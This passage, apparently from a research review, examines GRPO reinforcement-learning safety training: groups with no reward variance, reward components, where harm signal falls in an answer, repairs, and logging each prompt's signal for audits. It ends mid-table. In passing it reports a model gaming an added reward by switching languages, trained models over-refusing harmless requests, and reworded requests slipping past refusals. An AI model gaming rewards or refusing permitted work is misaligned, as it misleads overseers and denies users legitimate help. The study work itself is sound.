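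In the experiments, prompts with more varied rewards were more useful for training. Wang and colleagues ranked prompts for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by reward variance and trained a separate model on each quarter. The models trained on the two high-variance quarters reached success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, compared with 10.7% and 11.0% for the two low-variance quarters. They also measured gradients directly, but the paper describes the task gradients of the lowest-variance prompts as substantial in one place and nearly vanishing in another.

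However, reward variance is a poor measure of training signal when the rewards are very noisy. In a navigation task called FrozenLake, selecting high-variance prompts helped when up to half of the environment's behaviour was random. The benefit disappeared at 80% to 100% randomness, where chance alone made the rewards vary.

Wang and colleagues did not test removing the division by itself. Their closest comparison is between GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which removes the division but also changes how the method averages over tokens. GRPO averaged 67.5% over four tasks and Dr. GRPO 55.8%. Almost all of the gap came from FrozenLake, where rewards are pass-or-fail and GRPO scored 70.9% to Dr. GRPO's 23.2%. On the other three tasks, the methods were within a percentage point of each other.

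Dropping the division therefore has drawbacks. The division helps when small differences in reward are real, as Li and colleagues conclude, because it lets the model learn from them. It also gives prompts comparable weight when their graders use different scales. Without it, a risk category scored from 0 to 10 would get ten times the weight of one scored from 0 to 1. The division is hardest to justify when a learned safety grader gives nearly every refusal about 0.97.

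### When the reward has several parts

A group can also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with errors in the safety score. Many recipes add rewards for format, length or style to the main reward. Take the simplest case, r = S + λq, where S is the safety verdict, q scores the format and λ sets how much format counts. If all eight rollouts get the same verdict, then

Aᵢ = (λqᵢ − λq̄) / (λ · std(q)) = (qᵢ − q̄) / std(q)

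where q̄ is the mean format score. Both S and λ have dropped out. A developer might set λ to 0.01 so that format would hardly matter, but on this prompt format is the only thing that matters. Without the division, the advantage would be λ(qᵢ − q̄), and the small weight would keep the update small.

If the developer has stored the components separately, the advantage splits exactly into a safety part and a format part:

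Aᵢ = (Sᵢ − S̄) / std(r) + λ(qᵢ − q̄) / std(r)

Here is the split for some groups of eight, with λ = 0.1 and q equal to 1 for answers in the required format and 0 for the rest:

| Rollouts on the theft request | Total rewards | Advantages | Safety part | Format part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four refusals and four sets of tips, all in the format | 1.1 and 0.1 | ±1 | ±1 | 0 |
| Eight refusals, four in the format | 1.1 and 1.0 | ±1 | 0 | ±1 |
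| Eight sets of tips, four in the format | 0.1 and 0 | ±1 | 0 | ±1 |
| Eight refusals, all in the format | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting the prompts with non-zero advantages would not distinguish between the first three groups, but only the first group taught the model anything about whether to refuse. The third made the model more likely to write neatly formatted tips.

In the best measured example, Li, Liu and colleagues (*AdaC-GRPO*, 2026) trained a model on pictures of Sudoku puzzles. The reward was 1 for a correct grid, plus a graded score for format, but they ignored the format score when choosing which puzzles to train on. When training with DAPO's sampling reached the hardest puzzles, the correctness reward did not vary within 99.7% of groups. The format score could still vary in those groups, so a record of total reward alone might have shown many of them as active.

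They also tried giving partial credit for partly correct grids, which produces more variation in reward. Accuracy on the hardest puzzles was 21.9% with the all-or-nothing reward and zero with partial credit. They attribute the zero to partial credit rewarding the model for grids that looked right locally but broke the rules elsewhere.

Multiplying rewards has a different effect from adding them. Yuan and colleagues describe a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety. With this reward, eight completely unsafe answers all get zero, so the group produces no update. Eight completely safe answers get their helpfulness scores, which usually differ, so the prompt produces an update based on helpfulness. The developer may want that update, since some refusals are more useful than others, but it isn't evidence that the prompt taught the model to refuse.

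An extra component can also teach something nobody intended. Li, Zhang and colleagues multiplied correctness on mathematics problems by a score for unusual word sequences. The model often raised that score by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

A developer can split the reward into components only if they were scored separately. A single reward model may combine safety, tone and length into one number. The developer then needs a separate safety verdict on the same rollouts to find out which of these produced the update.

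### Where in the answer the signal falls

Even when the safety verdict varies, the model may learn less from the update than the update's size suggests. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the last word of a refusal gets as much credit as the first. Young (2026) proves in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that the credit for tokens after the point where harm is decided averages to zero.

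The proof tracks the expected harm, hₜ, as the model writes. This is the finished answer's harm score, averaged over all the ways the model might continue from the first t tokens. Suppose the model gives tips in a quarter of its answers to the theft request. Half of its answers start with "Sorry", and all of these refuse. The other half start with "Here is", followed equally often by "why I can't help" or "how to do it".

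| Token | What the model picks | Expected harm afterwards | Harm information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.25 | – |
| 1 | "Sorry" or "Here" | 0 or 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | "is", if it began with "Here" | Unchanged | 0 |
| 3 | "why" or "how", if it began with "Here" | 0 or 1 | 0.125 |
| 4 and later | The rest of the answer | Unchanged | 0 |

Harm information is the average squared change in expected harm at a token. Young proves that the values always add up to the variance of the harm score. Here they add up to 0.1875, the variance of a pass-or-fail verdict when a quarter of the answers are harmful. The variance measures how much safety signal a prompt can provide, and the harm information shows where in the answer that signal is.

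The gradient of the average harm is

∇E[Harm] = Σₜ E[ Cov( hₜ, ∇ log π(yₜ ∣ y₍<t₎) ) ]

where y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before position t, and the covariance is over the model's choice of the next token. The argument goes like this:

1. Write the final harm score as its average plus the change in expected harm at each token.
2. Changes before token t are already fixed when the model picks that token. They contribute nothing on average, because the gradient of log π averages to zero over the possible tokens.
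3. Changes after token t average to zero once the model has picked it, since hₜ already accounts for all the possible continuations.
4. Only the change at token t itself remains, and this gives the covariance.

If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero. Young calls the point after which this always holds the harm horizon, which is the third token in the example. When harm is mostly but not entirely decided, the squared length of a token position's contribution is at most a constant times its harm information, so the signal fades gradually.

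The theorem assumes a fixed, known harm score that depends only on the output, and it considers a single prompt in a single turn. A learned grader's errors may create signal in places where the real harm is already settled. Language models also give every continuation some probability, so the gradient is exactly zero only if no continuation could change the score. A grader that gives credit for stopping halfway through harmful instructions would move the horizon later, and for some requests, a long answer becomes harmful only near its end.

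The result also applies to the average gradient. A single GRPO update from eight rollouts still changes the probabilities of later tokens. If a refusal is 60 tokens long and the verdict is settled after three, the other 57 carry an advantage whose effect would average out over many samples. An auditor who added up advantages token by token would mostly be counting noise. The cancellation also fails if the implementation divides each answer's contribution by its length, as the original GRPO does. Later tokens then affect the weight of the update, which favours short answers among those with positive advantages for reasons that have little to do with safety.

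Because a model uses the same parameters at every position, training on the first few words also changes what it writes later. Young shows that changes past the horizon, the point after which expected harm can no longer change, are uncorrelated with expected harm. This follows almost directly from the horizon's definition. The result doesn't rule out that some of these changes happen to help a model recover from a bad start.

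In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests. Consistent with the general pattern, the KL divergence between the two versions fell from about 1.8 at the first tokens to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. The researchers attribute the drop to autoregressive training, in which gradients are weaker at later positions regardless of where harm is decided. The measurement can't show which explanation is right, and it also includes the effects of training unrelated to safety.

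Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give another reason why supervised fine-tuning and DPO can concentrate on early tokens. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, they argue that once a refusal has begun, even the base model can predict how it continues, which leaves little to learn. They prove that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its token probabilities is smaller than C · √(2ε), where C is a constant. In two Llama base models, they found that the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. With ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which is too loose to show that the gradient is small. In supervised training, the gradient on the raw score of a token with probability 0.5 is still half its maximum, so this effect probably weakens the training signal from later tokens without removing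 it.

A prompt can look well trained when the model has mainly learned how to begin its answer. Suppose the theft request produced evenly split groups at 40 training steps, and the model now refuses it every time. The record would show a strong safety signal, but not whether the model would stop if its answer had already started with tips. Young recommends testing this by measuring how likely the model is to switch to refusing from several points inside a harmful answer.

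## How often do safety prompts fall silent, and what restores the signal?

Many papers on safety training report signs of silent groups, such as a reward that soon stops rising, but few count the groups. Chen and colleagues give the clearest count. They ran plain GRPO on Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models with harmful prompts, eight answers per prompt and a pass-or-fail safety reward. About half of the groups contained only unsafe answers. The share of silent groups must have been higher if any groups contained only safe answers.

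If the models were equally likely to answer every prompt safely, that probability p would have to be about 8% for half of the groups of eight answers to be all-unsafe, since (1 − p)⁸ = 0.5. But before safety training, the four main models in the paper answered between 43% and 65% of HarmBench requests safely. The training prompts were therefore probably harder than HarmBench or varied widely in difficulty, with many that the models almost never refused.

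### Drift without a safety direction

The KL and entropy terms still act on an all-unsafe group, and together they flatten the model's distribution over unsafe answers. Chen and colleagues prove this as follows:

1. Consider only the answers that the model can realistically reach, and assume that they are all unsafe and earn the same reward. The reward then has no influence on which of them the model should prefer.
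2. Write p for an answer's new probability and r for its probability under the starting model. What remains to maximise is λ_KL · Σ p log r − (λ_KL + λ_H) · Σ p log p, where the two λs are the weights of the KL and entropy terms.
3. The probabilities have to add up to 1. At the maximum, log p = α log r + a constant, with α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H).
4. If one answer used to be R times as likely as another, it is now R^α times as likely. Since α is below 1, the common answers lose probability and the rare ones gain it.

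Safety drops out at the first step, so the model's answers to the prompt can keep changing without becoming any safer.

How much the probabilities of unsafe answers change depends on the KL and entropy weights, both of which Chen and colleagues set to 1.0. Kim and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.001, and *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. With a KL weight of 0.04 and an entropy weight of 0.001, for example, α would be 0.976. Two unsafe answers at 80% and 20% would then move only to 79.5% and 20.5%, compared with 67% and 33% when the weights are equal. The choice of equal weights may therefore explain much of the growing variety of unsafe answers in the training runs.

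The assumption that every reachable answer is unsafe also matters. Suppose the model gives one set of theft tips 79% of the time, another set 20% of the time, and refuses 1% of the time. With equal weights, flattening would raise the refusal rate to 7%, and the chance of at least one refusal in a group of eight would rise from 8% to 44%. The entropy bonus would then help restore the training signal. The gain would be smaller with real text, because many of the rare answers that flattening makes more likely are neither tips nor refusals.

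### Refusing the plain request and answering the rewritten one

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe a model that produced both kinds of uniform group. They trained this "defender", starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 rewritten ones. It refused nearly all of the plain requests and complied with nearly all of the rewritten ones.

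If a developer put both versions in the same risk category, the category's average safety rate would be about 50%, but nearly every group would be all safe or all unsafe.

The defender's reward was zero for complying and between 0.55 and 1 for refusing, depending on how well it explained the refusal and whether it pointed the user to something constructive. Markasserithodi and colleagues write that plain requests and rewritten ones both give almost no gradient. This is true of a rewritten request when all the answers comply and score zero. But eight refusals of a plain request still get full-sized advantages if their quality scores differ. In a log of total rewards, the rewritten requests would therefore look silent, while the plain ones would look active even though the defender already refused them.

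Even so, the defender refused 48% of the rewritten requests after GRPO, up from 0%, possibly because its true refusal rate at the start was slightly above zero. At a rate of 1%, about 8% of groups of eight would contain a refusal, or about 62 groups in one pass through 800 prompts. A single refusal in a group with seven compliant answers has an advantage of +2.65, whatever its quality score. Because training on any prompt updates the same parameters, a few such groups could make refusals more common on the other rewritten requests, which would then produce more mixed groups. Training on better refusals of the plain requests may also have carried over to the rewritten ones. The reported figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

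### When the reward levels off

All-safe groups are the more likely cause of silence when training on harmful prompts goes well. They may explain why the reward levelled off and the answers got shorter when Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on harmful prompts alone. The researchers' reward function gives exactly 1 to any answer whose worst score from the moderation classifier is below 0.1. A careful refusal, a blank answer and the remark that cocktails are sweet can all earn that reward when the prompt asks how to make a Molotov cocktail. A group of eight such answers is silent because they all get the same reward, even though the classifier's raw scores differ, so training doesn't favour the careful refusal over the blank answer. Kim and colleagues don't report how many groups were silent, so the link between the plateau and silence is an inference.

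Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed a similar run in more detail in *DeShortcut-Align*. The safety reward was already near its maximum at step 40, but refusals of harmless requests kept rising until about step 100. After that, the size of the training loss fell sharply, which they interpret as a vanishing signal. Their interpretation is plausible, but the loss is a rough measure of the signal. On the first step with a fresh batch, GRPO's loss is the negative of the average advantage, which is zero for every group, whether silent or mixed. The rewards within each group would be better evidence.

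In a third case, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used GRPO to try to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer. Its rate of unsafe responses went from 15.4% to 15.2%, a change well within the margin of error. They offer silent groups as an explanation but don't report how common these were. Since about 85% of the model's responses were safe before training, many of the silent groups probably contained only safe responses.

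### Repairs and what they do to a silent group

Developers have tried to restore the signal in several ways, which do quite different things to a prompt that has fallen silent:

| Repair | Effect on an all-unsafe prompt | Effect on an all-safe prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Another prompt takes its place | Another prompt takes its place |
| Dropping easy prompts beforehand | It stays, though often with a lower chance of selection | It never enters training |
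| Artificial advantages | Its sampled answers become less likely | Depends on the method |
| Changing how the model samples | A refusal becomes more likely | A lapse may become more likely |
| Safe reference answers | The model imitates a refusal from outside the group | The model imitates the reference here too |
| Supervised training on rare good answers | The model imitates its own best refusal, if it has one | The model repeats what it already does |

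**Resampling.** DAPO's dynamic sampling fills the batch with mixed groups, but the prompts it discards still provide no training signal. A developer could instead keep sampling the same prompt until a mixed group appears. This takes 1 / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G) groups on average, where p is the refusal rate and G is the group size. If the model refuses 1% of the time, that is about 13 groups of eight, or just over 100 rollouts. At 0.1% it is about 1,000 rollouts, and at zero a mixed group never appears.

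*Prompt replay* (2026) avoids some of this computation by storing prompts that recently gave a strong signal and reusing them. In its experiments, which did not involve safety, accuracy rose faster than in the baseline run, but the two runs eventually reached similar accuracy. Auditors of such a run have to count how often each prompt was reused, since a small set of prompts may account for much of the training.

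In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) sample several answers to each prompt before reinforcement learning begins. They define a prompt's difficulty as 1 minus its average reward and discard the easiest prompts, on the grounds that their gradient vanishes. They then draw from the remaining prompts with a probability that peaks at a target difficulty, set according to the model's size. Training converged on the selected prompts but not on randomly drawn ones.

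However, average reward is only a proxy for variation in reward. Eight answers average 0.5 if four score 1 and four score 0, but also if all eight score 0.5, and only the first case gives GRPO useful differences to learn from. The screening also measured the model before reinforcement learning, so a prompt that was moderately difficult then may be silent 50 steps later.

**Artificial advantages.** Other methods give a silent group non-zero advantages. RL-ZVP, described in *EP-GRPO*, bases them on the model's uncertainty at each token. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) changes the reward statistics that GRPO uses to calculate advantages.

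A simple version would add an imaginary ninth answer with a perfect score to eight unsafe answers that score zero. The mean becomes 0.11 and the standard deviation 0.31, so each real answer gets an advantage of −0.35. This makes the eight answers less likely, but the probability they lose goes mostly to other answers that were already likely. On a prompt that the model almost never refuses, those are other unsafe answers, so the restored signal doesn't push the model towards refusing.

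**Changing how the model samples.** *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tries to revive prompts that have stopped giving a signal. It uses each prompt's history to adjust the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Its experiments cover only mathematics, but Latif and colleagues measured how temperature affects safety in OLMo 3 7B, an open model. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 increased unsafe answers from 3.4% to 8.3% on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests. If every prompt had the same rate of unsafe answers, the share of groups of eight answers containing both safe and unsafe ones would rise from 24% to 50%.

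But these extra lapses may not teach the model much. A second judge found that the share of answers fulfilling the harmful request fell from 15.6% to 5.7%, so some of the new "unsafe" answers may have been too garbled to be useful.

For prompts that the model usually answers unsafely, Latif and colleagues add a system prompt during training that tells the model to refuse harmful requests. They remove this instruction for testing, and the grader never sees it. The instruction should produce more safe rollouts, but their GRPO run included it and still didn't make the model safer.

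Evolution strategies worked better. This method makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes and moves the parameters towards the copies that score best. With a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, it cut unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%. This isn't a fair comparison with GRPO, because the runs used different prompts and numbers of rollouts. Evolution strategies also make auditing harder, because each copy gets one average score over ten prompts, so there is no advantage to record for each prompt.

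**Safe reference answers.** Beacon, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, gives the model a refusal to imitate. For each harmful prompt x, it adds this term to the GRPO objective:

(1/T) · Σₜ log π(y\*ₜ ∣ x, y\*₍<t₎)

Here y\* is a safe reference answer of T tokens, including its reasoning. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning inside the reinforcement learning stage, so it works even if the model has never refused the prompt. The reference answers come from the training data of *ThinkSafe* (2026), an earlier method based on safe answers that models generate themselves.

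Beacon applies the term to every harmful prompt, whether or not its group is silent. A log of only rewards and advantages would show an all-unsafe prompt as having no effect, even though the model had trained on a complete refusal.

**Supervised training on rare good answers.** After GRPO, Markasserithodi and colleagues sampled many answers to each rewritten request at a high temperature and kept the best confirmed refusal. If the defender never refused a request, another model wrote the refusal. They then fine-tuned the defender on these refusals, along with its refusals of plain requests and helpful answers to ordinary ones. An auditor would want to know which model wrote each refusal, since only the other model's refusals introduce behaviour that the defender hadn't shown.

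### How the repairs compare on Qwen3-8B

Chen and colleagues compared Beacon with other methods on Qwen3-8B. Their "safety error" is the average of four percentages, namely the rates of harmful answers on three tests and the refusal rate on the harmless requests in XSTest. The table separates the two:

| Method | Harmful answers, average of three tests | Refusals of harmless requests | Safety error |
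|---|---|---|---|
| No safety post-training | 25.96% | 0.40% | 19.57% |
| GRPO | 20.03% | 2.00% | 15.52% |
| NGRPO | 20.65% | 2.40% | 16.09% |
| GDPO | 20.93% | 1.60% | 16.10% |
| MDP-GRPO | 21.25% | 2.40% | 16.54% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 16.12% | 1.60% | 12.49% |
| ThinkSafe | 5.60% | 1.20% | 4.50% |
| Beacon | 2.10% | 1.20% | 1.88% |

NGRPO, GDPO and MDP-GRPO are general fixes for weak or missing advantages, and none of them beat plain GRPO. This fits the idea that a safety prompt needs a signal in the right direction, not just any signal. But the test is narrow, because GDPO was designed for several rewards at once, MDP-GRPO was designed for instructions with several constraints, and the comparison leaves out DAPO's resampling.

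ThinkSafe is the most informative baseline because it uses supervised fine-tuning without GRPO, and its training data comes from the same source as Beacon's. Training the model to imitate safe answers therefore closes most of the gap between GRPO and Beacon. The choice of judge doesn't explain the results, since human raters put the error at 16.78% for GRPO and 1.94% for Beacon.

Beacon also differs from GRPO in three other ways. It ranks the rollouts in a group by advantage, pairs the highest with the lowest and so on, and drops the pairs with the smallest gaps. On harmless prompts, it changes the reward to the smaller of two numbers, the safety score and the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores, so that a safe but useless answer scores badly. It also adds a KL penalty that applies only to harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues tested these parts in different combinations:

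| Parts of Beacon in use | Safe rollouts on harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless requests | Reported safety error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 24.34% | 10.20% | 5.16% |
| Filter and reference answers | 49.74% | 14.40% | 2.36% |
| Everything except reference answers | 50.38% | 1.60% | 4.68% |
| Everything except the filter | 50.46% | 1.40% | 5.42% |
| Everything | 50.64% | 1.20% | 1.88% |

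Adding reference answers to the filter doubled the share of safe rollouts, from 24.34% to 49.74%. The references weren't necessary for that increase, because the full method without them reached 50.38% with its changes to the reward and the KL penalty. They did reduce the full method's safety error, from 4.68% to 1.88%.

The error column needs caution because the two tables can't both use the same definition throughout. If the second row's 2.36% were the average of four equally weighted parts, including a 14.40% refusal rate, it would be at least 3.6%. The filter alone also lowers the error to 5.16%, compared with 15.52% for plain GRPO, which is surprising because discarding rollouts can't turn a silent group into a mixed one.

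Silent groups may not be the only reason plain GRPO did badly. The baseline also used the KL weight of 1.0, which could have kept it close to the original model. GRPO's results also varied by model. It cut the safety error of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 39.10% to 16.12%, but raised Qwen3-4B's from 22.58% to 24.94%. Most of that rise came from the StrongREJECT test, where harmful answers went from 8% to 32%. Silent groups alone would leave a model unchanged, so something else must have made Qwen3-4B worse.

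### What the repairs cost

A stronger push towards refusing can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In Liu and colleagues' tests, plain GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 74%, averaged over three benchmarks. With their own method, the rate was 31%. Much of the improvement came from harmless training prompts that contain the same sensitive words as the harmful ones. Without these prompts, the rate was 70%.

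Sun and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Adding harmless prompts reduced false refusals from 47.67% to 22.33%, while the rate of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 98.99% to 96.05%. The harmless prompts supply a separate signal that penalises refusing everything, but they don't restore the signal from prompts that have fallen silent.

The final CHASE defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it refused more of the harmless requests in XSTest, mainly those involving fiction or role-play. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversational ability, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Markasserithodi and colleagues added harmless prompts only in the supervised stage, after GRPO, which may have been too late to prevent this.

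Discarding silent groups also changes the mix of risk categories. *EP-GRPO* cites a method called MT-GRPO, whose developers found that the share of prompts with no gradient varies drastically from task to task. MT-GRPO uses a sampler that keeps the tasks in fixed proportions. This would work for risk categories too, but it would require more sampling. If 10% of privacy groups and 90% of self-harm groups are silent, as in the earlier example, a developer needs to draw nine times as many self-harm groups as privacy groups to get equal numbers of mixed groups. Even then, the self-harm signal might come from a small fraction of the category's prompts, many of them sampled repeatedly.

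### From small open models to frontier training

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Chen et al. and Markasserithodi et al. also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The algebra of silent groups is the same at any model size. But how often they occur depends on the model's chance of answering each prompt safely, which differs a great deal between a small open model and a leading commercial one.

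In the safety tests by Latif and colleagues, three large commercial models gave unsafe answers to between 2.5% and 5.5% of harmful requests, while two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models did so for more than half. If every request had a 4% chance of an unsafe answer, 72% of groups of eight answers would be silent, practically all because every answer was safe. Frontier developers who train on ordinary harmful requests are therefore more likely to have too many all-safe groups than the all-unsafe groups that Chen and colleagues found. Reflection dropped safety tasks that its model already handled, which is consistent with this.

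A developer that trains on reworded requests could get many mixed groups even from a model that refuses nearly every plain request. By SORRY-Bench's own measure, Claude Opus 4.8 fulfilled 23% of the original requests but 58% when they were reworded in the most effective of 20 ways. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 17% and 26%. These figures are for finished models, which were presumably less safe earlier in training.

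In the largest experiment, Sun and colleagues applied their method to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, using 15,000 prompts and 1,024 processors. The share of safe answers on one benchmark rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share of responses whose reasoning correctly identified the risk rose from 38% to 73%. Reinforcement learning on prompts chosen for their difficulty can therefore improve safety at that scale. The experiment doesn't show how many groups were silent. Nor does it show whether choosing prompts by difficulty caused the improvement, because the paper reports no run of that size with randomly drawn prompts.

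## How can developers record the signal from each prompt?

Developers can easily count silent groups during training, because the training program calculates every reward anyway, but they can count them afterwards only if they kept the rewards. Several open training libraries already log a running count. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, which documents part of the company's TRL library, lists `frac_reward_zero_std`, the fraction of samples in a batch whose group has no spread in reward. *Training Metrics*, from the image-generator training library verl-omni, describes a similar metric and treats a value that stays above 0.5 as a warning sign. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) logs how much silent groups shrink the effective batch.

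These metrics are averages over a batch, so they don't show which prompts were silent. Rickesh, Vinodh and Kamath ran into this problem in *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), after training Google's Gemma-4-12B to answer multiple-choice questions about driving scenes. The fraction of silent groups reached 1.00 during the run. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 73.8% to 75.4%, but correct answers on the 659 questions about predicting hazards fell from 542 to 530.

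The results suggest that training made the model better at routine questions but worse at rare hazards, though a drop of 12 answers could also be chance. A record for each prompt would at least have shown whether the hazard questions produced any signal. Nobody had stored a fingerprint of the training file either, so the researchers worked from a recovered file with the same number of questions and the same mix of answers. They don't claim that the model saw all 12,297 questions in it.

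### What to store for each group

A signal record has one entry for each group, with details of each rollout inside it. An entry for the theft request might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text and identifier | "How can I learn to steal people's wallets?", no. 412 | Finding the same prompt at other steps and stages |
| Risk category | Illicit wrongdoing, policy version 3 | Adding up the signal by category |
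| Step | Reinforcement learning, step 40 | Matching the entry to a saved copy of the model |
| Group size | 8 | Working out how likely silence was by chance |
| Rewards by component | Safety: six 1s and two 0s; format: eight 1s | Separating safety from everything else |
| Advantages | Six of +0.58 and two of −1.73 | Seeing the weight on each rollout |
| Clipped tokens | 12 of 480 | Finding tokens that stopped contributing |
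| KL contribution | 0.002 per rollout | Finding movement that the rewards didn't cause |
| Outcome | Used | Checking whether the group reached the update |

Some of these fields look redundant but can still be needed. For example, an auditor can usually recalculate a prompt's advantages from its rewards, but if the developer used TRL's option to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, the advantages also depend on the rewards of other prompts.

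Clipping has no effect under TRL's default of one update per batch of rollouts, but another correction can still remove answers. TRL can generate rollouts with separate, faster software, whose token probabilities differ slightly from those of the training software. One setting gives zero weight to tokens or whole answers whose probabilities differ too much between the two. If this removes the only unsafe answer from a group of eight, the seven refusals keep their advantages of +0.38, but the unsafe answer's negative advantage no longer offsets them. Developers should record the number of these removals along with the number of clipped tokens.

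The numbers take up little space. Six four-byte numbers for each of eight rollouts come to 192 bytes per group, so a million groups need about 0.2 gigabytes, plus the identifiers. The text of the rollouts, at 500 tokens each, would add roughly 16 gigabytes. It is worth keeping because an auditor can use it to regrade the rollouts with a better grader.

A collection of harmful requests is sensitive, so a developer might prefer to keep only a hash of each prompt, a short fingerprint calculated from its text. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that a prompt someone supplies later is the one the model saw. But nobody can read the request from the hash alone, which makes it impossible to correct a wrong category or recalculate a gradient. Hashes also make near-copies look unrelated, because adding one space to the theft request produces a completely different hash. If the developer keeps only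 the text, an auditor may be unable to prove that it is the original, as happened with the recovered file in the driving experiment. The safest choice is to keep both and restrict access to the text.

### Logging before the filter

Prompts can drop out of training at several points, and a log that starts at the update misses them all. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) surveys methods that choose which prompts to use:

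| When prompts drop out | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | POLARIS removes prompts that the model solves in all of eight attempts | The results of the attempts |
| Between training stages | POLARIS removes prompts with accuracy above 90% | The accuracy and the stage |
| Before generation | GRESO skips a prompt more often the longer its run of silent groups | Each skip, with no rewards |
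| After grading | DAPO discards silent groups and draws new prompts | All the rewards, and the reason for discarding |
| After grading | VCRL discards groups with little spread and reuses earlier prompts | The same, plus the source of the replacement |

*Act Only When It Pays*, the paper that introduced GRESO, reports that prompts that are uninformative in one pass through the data are likely to stay so for a while. GRESO relies on this finding to skip such prompts, which saves computation but also means developers stop collecting evidence about them. If the model later begins to answer a skipped prompt unsafely, the record won't show it until the system samples that prompt again.

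The outcome field needs more than two values, because a group can go unused even when its rewards vary. *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes a system for writing database queries that draws 12 candidate prompts for every place in the batch and generates 16 answers to each. The system fills the batch with groups whose rewards vary. If more than one in 12 candidates produces such a group, some useful groups go unused because the batch is full. An auditor should be able to tell these from silent groups, whose rewards are all the same.

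This system also discards groups before the training software calculates token probabilities, so those groups never get values for clipped tokens or KL. Developers should leave those fields blank in the record, since a zero would look like a measured value.

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) points out that when a system replaces discarded groups, every step trains on the same number of rollouts. Developers therefore can't tell from the batch size how many groups were discarded. The paper also uses different filters for different methods, and one filter drops a group only when every answer fails. In safety training, that filter would keep the all-safe groups and drop the all-unsafe ones, so the record should state which filter the developers used.

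A log that begins after the filter can omit nearly half of a run's rollouts. In an experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* found that dropping groups with no training signal left 62.4% of the rollouts in use. With DAPO's resampling, only 54.4% were in use, and the run generated 1.8 times as many rollouts.

### Measures that need only the rewards

The cheapest measure of a prompt's signal is the spread of its rewards, which GRPO already calculates. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, turns it into a measure for a whole batch of N groups:

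ACR = (number of groups with σ < τ) / N

ACR stands for Advantage Collapse Rate, σ is the standard deviation of a group's rewards, and τ is a small threshold, typically 0.000001. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the opposite quantity, the share of prompts whose rewards have some spread.

When the ACR researchers trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, the average ACR under plain GRPO ranged from 28% for the largest to 45% for the smallest. They then compared 245 configurations, combining five model sizes, seven levels of difficulty and seven group sizes. The average ACR over the first 100 of 500 steps predicted final accuracy with an R² of 0.617, meaning that it accounted for about 62% of the variation. The fitted line was

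accuracy = 51.4 − 29.6 × ACR

The predicted accuracy therefore falls by about five percentage points when the ACR rises from 28% to 45%. Some of that difference could come from model size rather than silent groups, because larger models tend to be more accurate and to have fewer silent groups.

ACR also combines groups that are all wrong with groups that are all correct, though the two mean opposite things for safety. When the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% were all correct. In safety training, the first kind would correspond to prompts on which the model keeps failing, and the second to prompts it already handles. The study covers only mathematics and has no breakdown by category, so it doesn't show whether ACR would predict how safe a model becomes.

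A second measure is the share of rollouts with an advantage close to zero, P(|A| < δ). Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, trained a model to operate phone apps and set δ to 0.01. The share rose from 14% at the start of reinforcement learning to 48% later. With pass-or-fail rewards, this measure adds nothing to the count of silent groups, because the smallest absolute advantage in a mixed group of eight is 0.38. It is useful with graded rewards, because a mixed group can then contain a few rollouts that score close to the group's average and so get almost no weight.

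The third measure adds up the sizes of the advantages, ignoring their signs. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Is Better*, prove that with pass-or-fail rewards

Σ|Aᵢ| = 2G · √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of rollouts that pass. This follows from the advantages given earlier. The k passing rollouts contribute k(G − k)/(Gs) in total and the failing ones contribute the same amount. Since k(G − k) equals G²s², the total is 2Gs. The sum is therefore just the reward spread multiplied by 2G, and it ranks prompts in the same order.

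Dai and colleagues describe the sum as an upper bound on the size of a prompt's update and a good approximation to it. The bound holds if the answers' gradients all have at most unit length, but the approximation also requires that they don't cancel out. The table compares the three measures on groups of eight:

| Group | Reward spread | Share with \|A\| < 0.01 | Σ\|A\| | Likely size of the actual update |
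|---|---|---|---|---|
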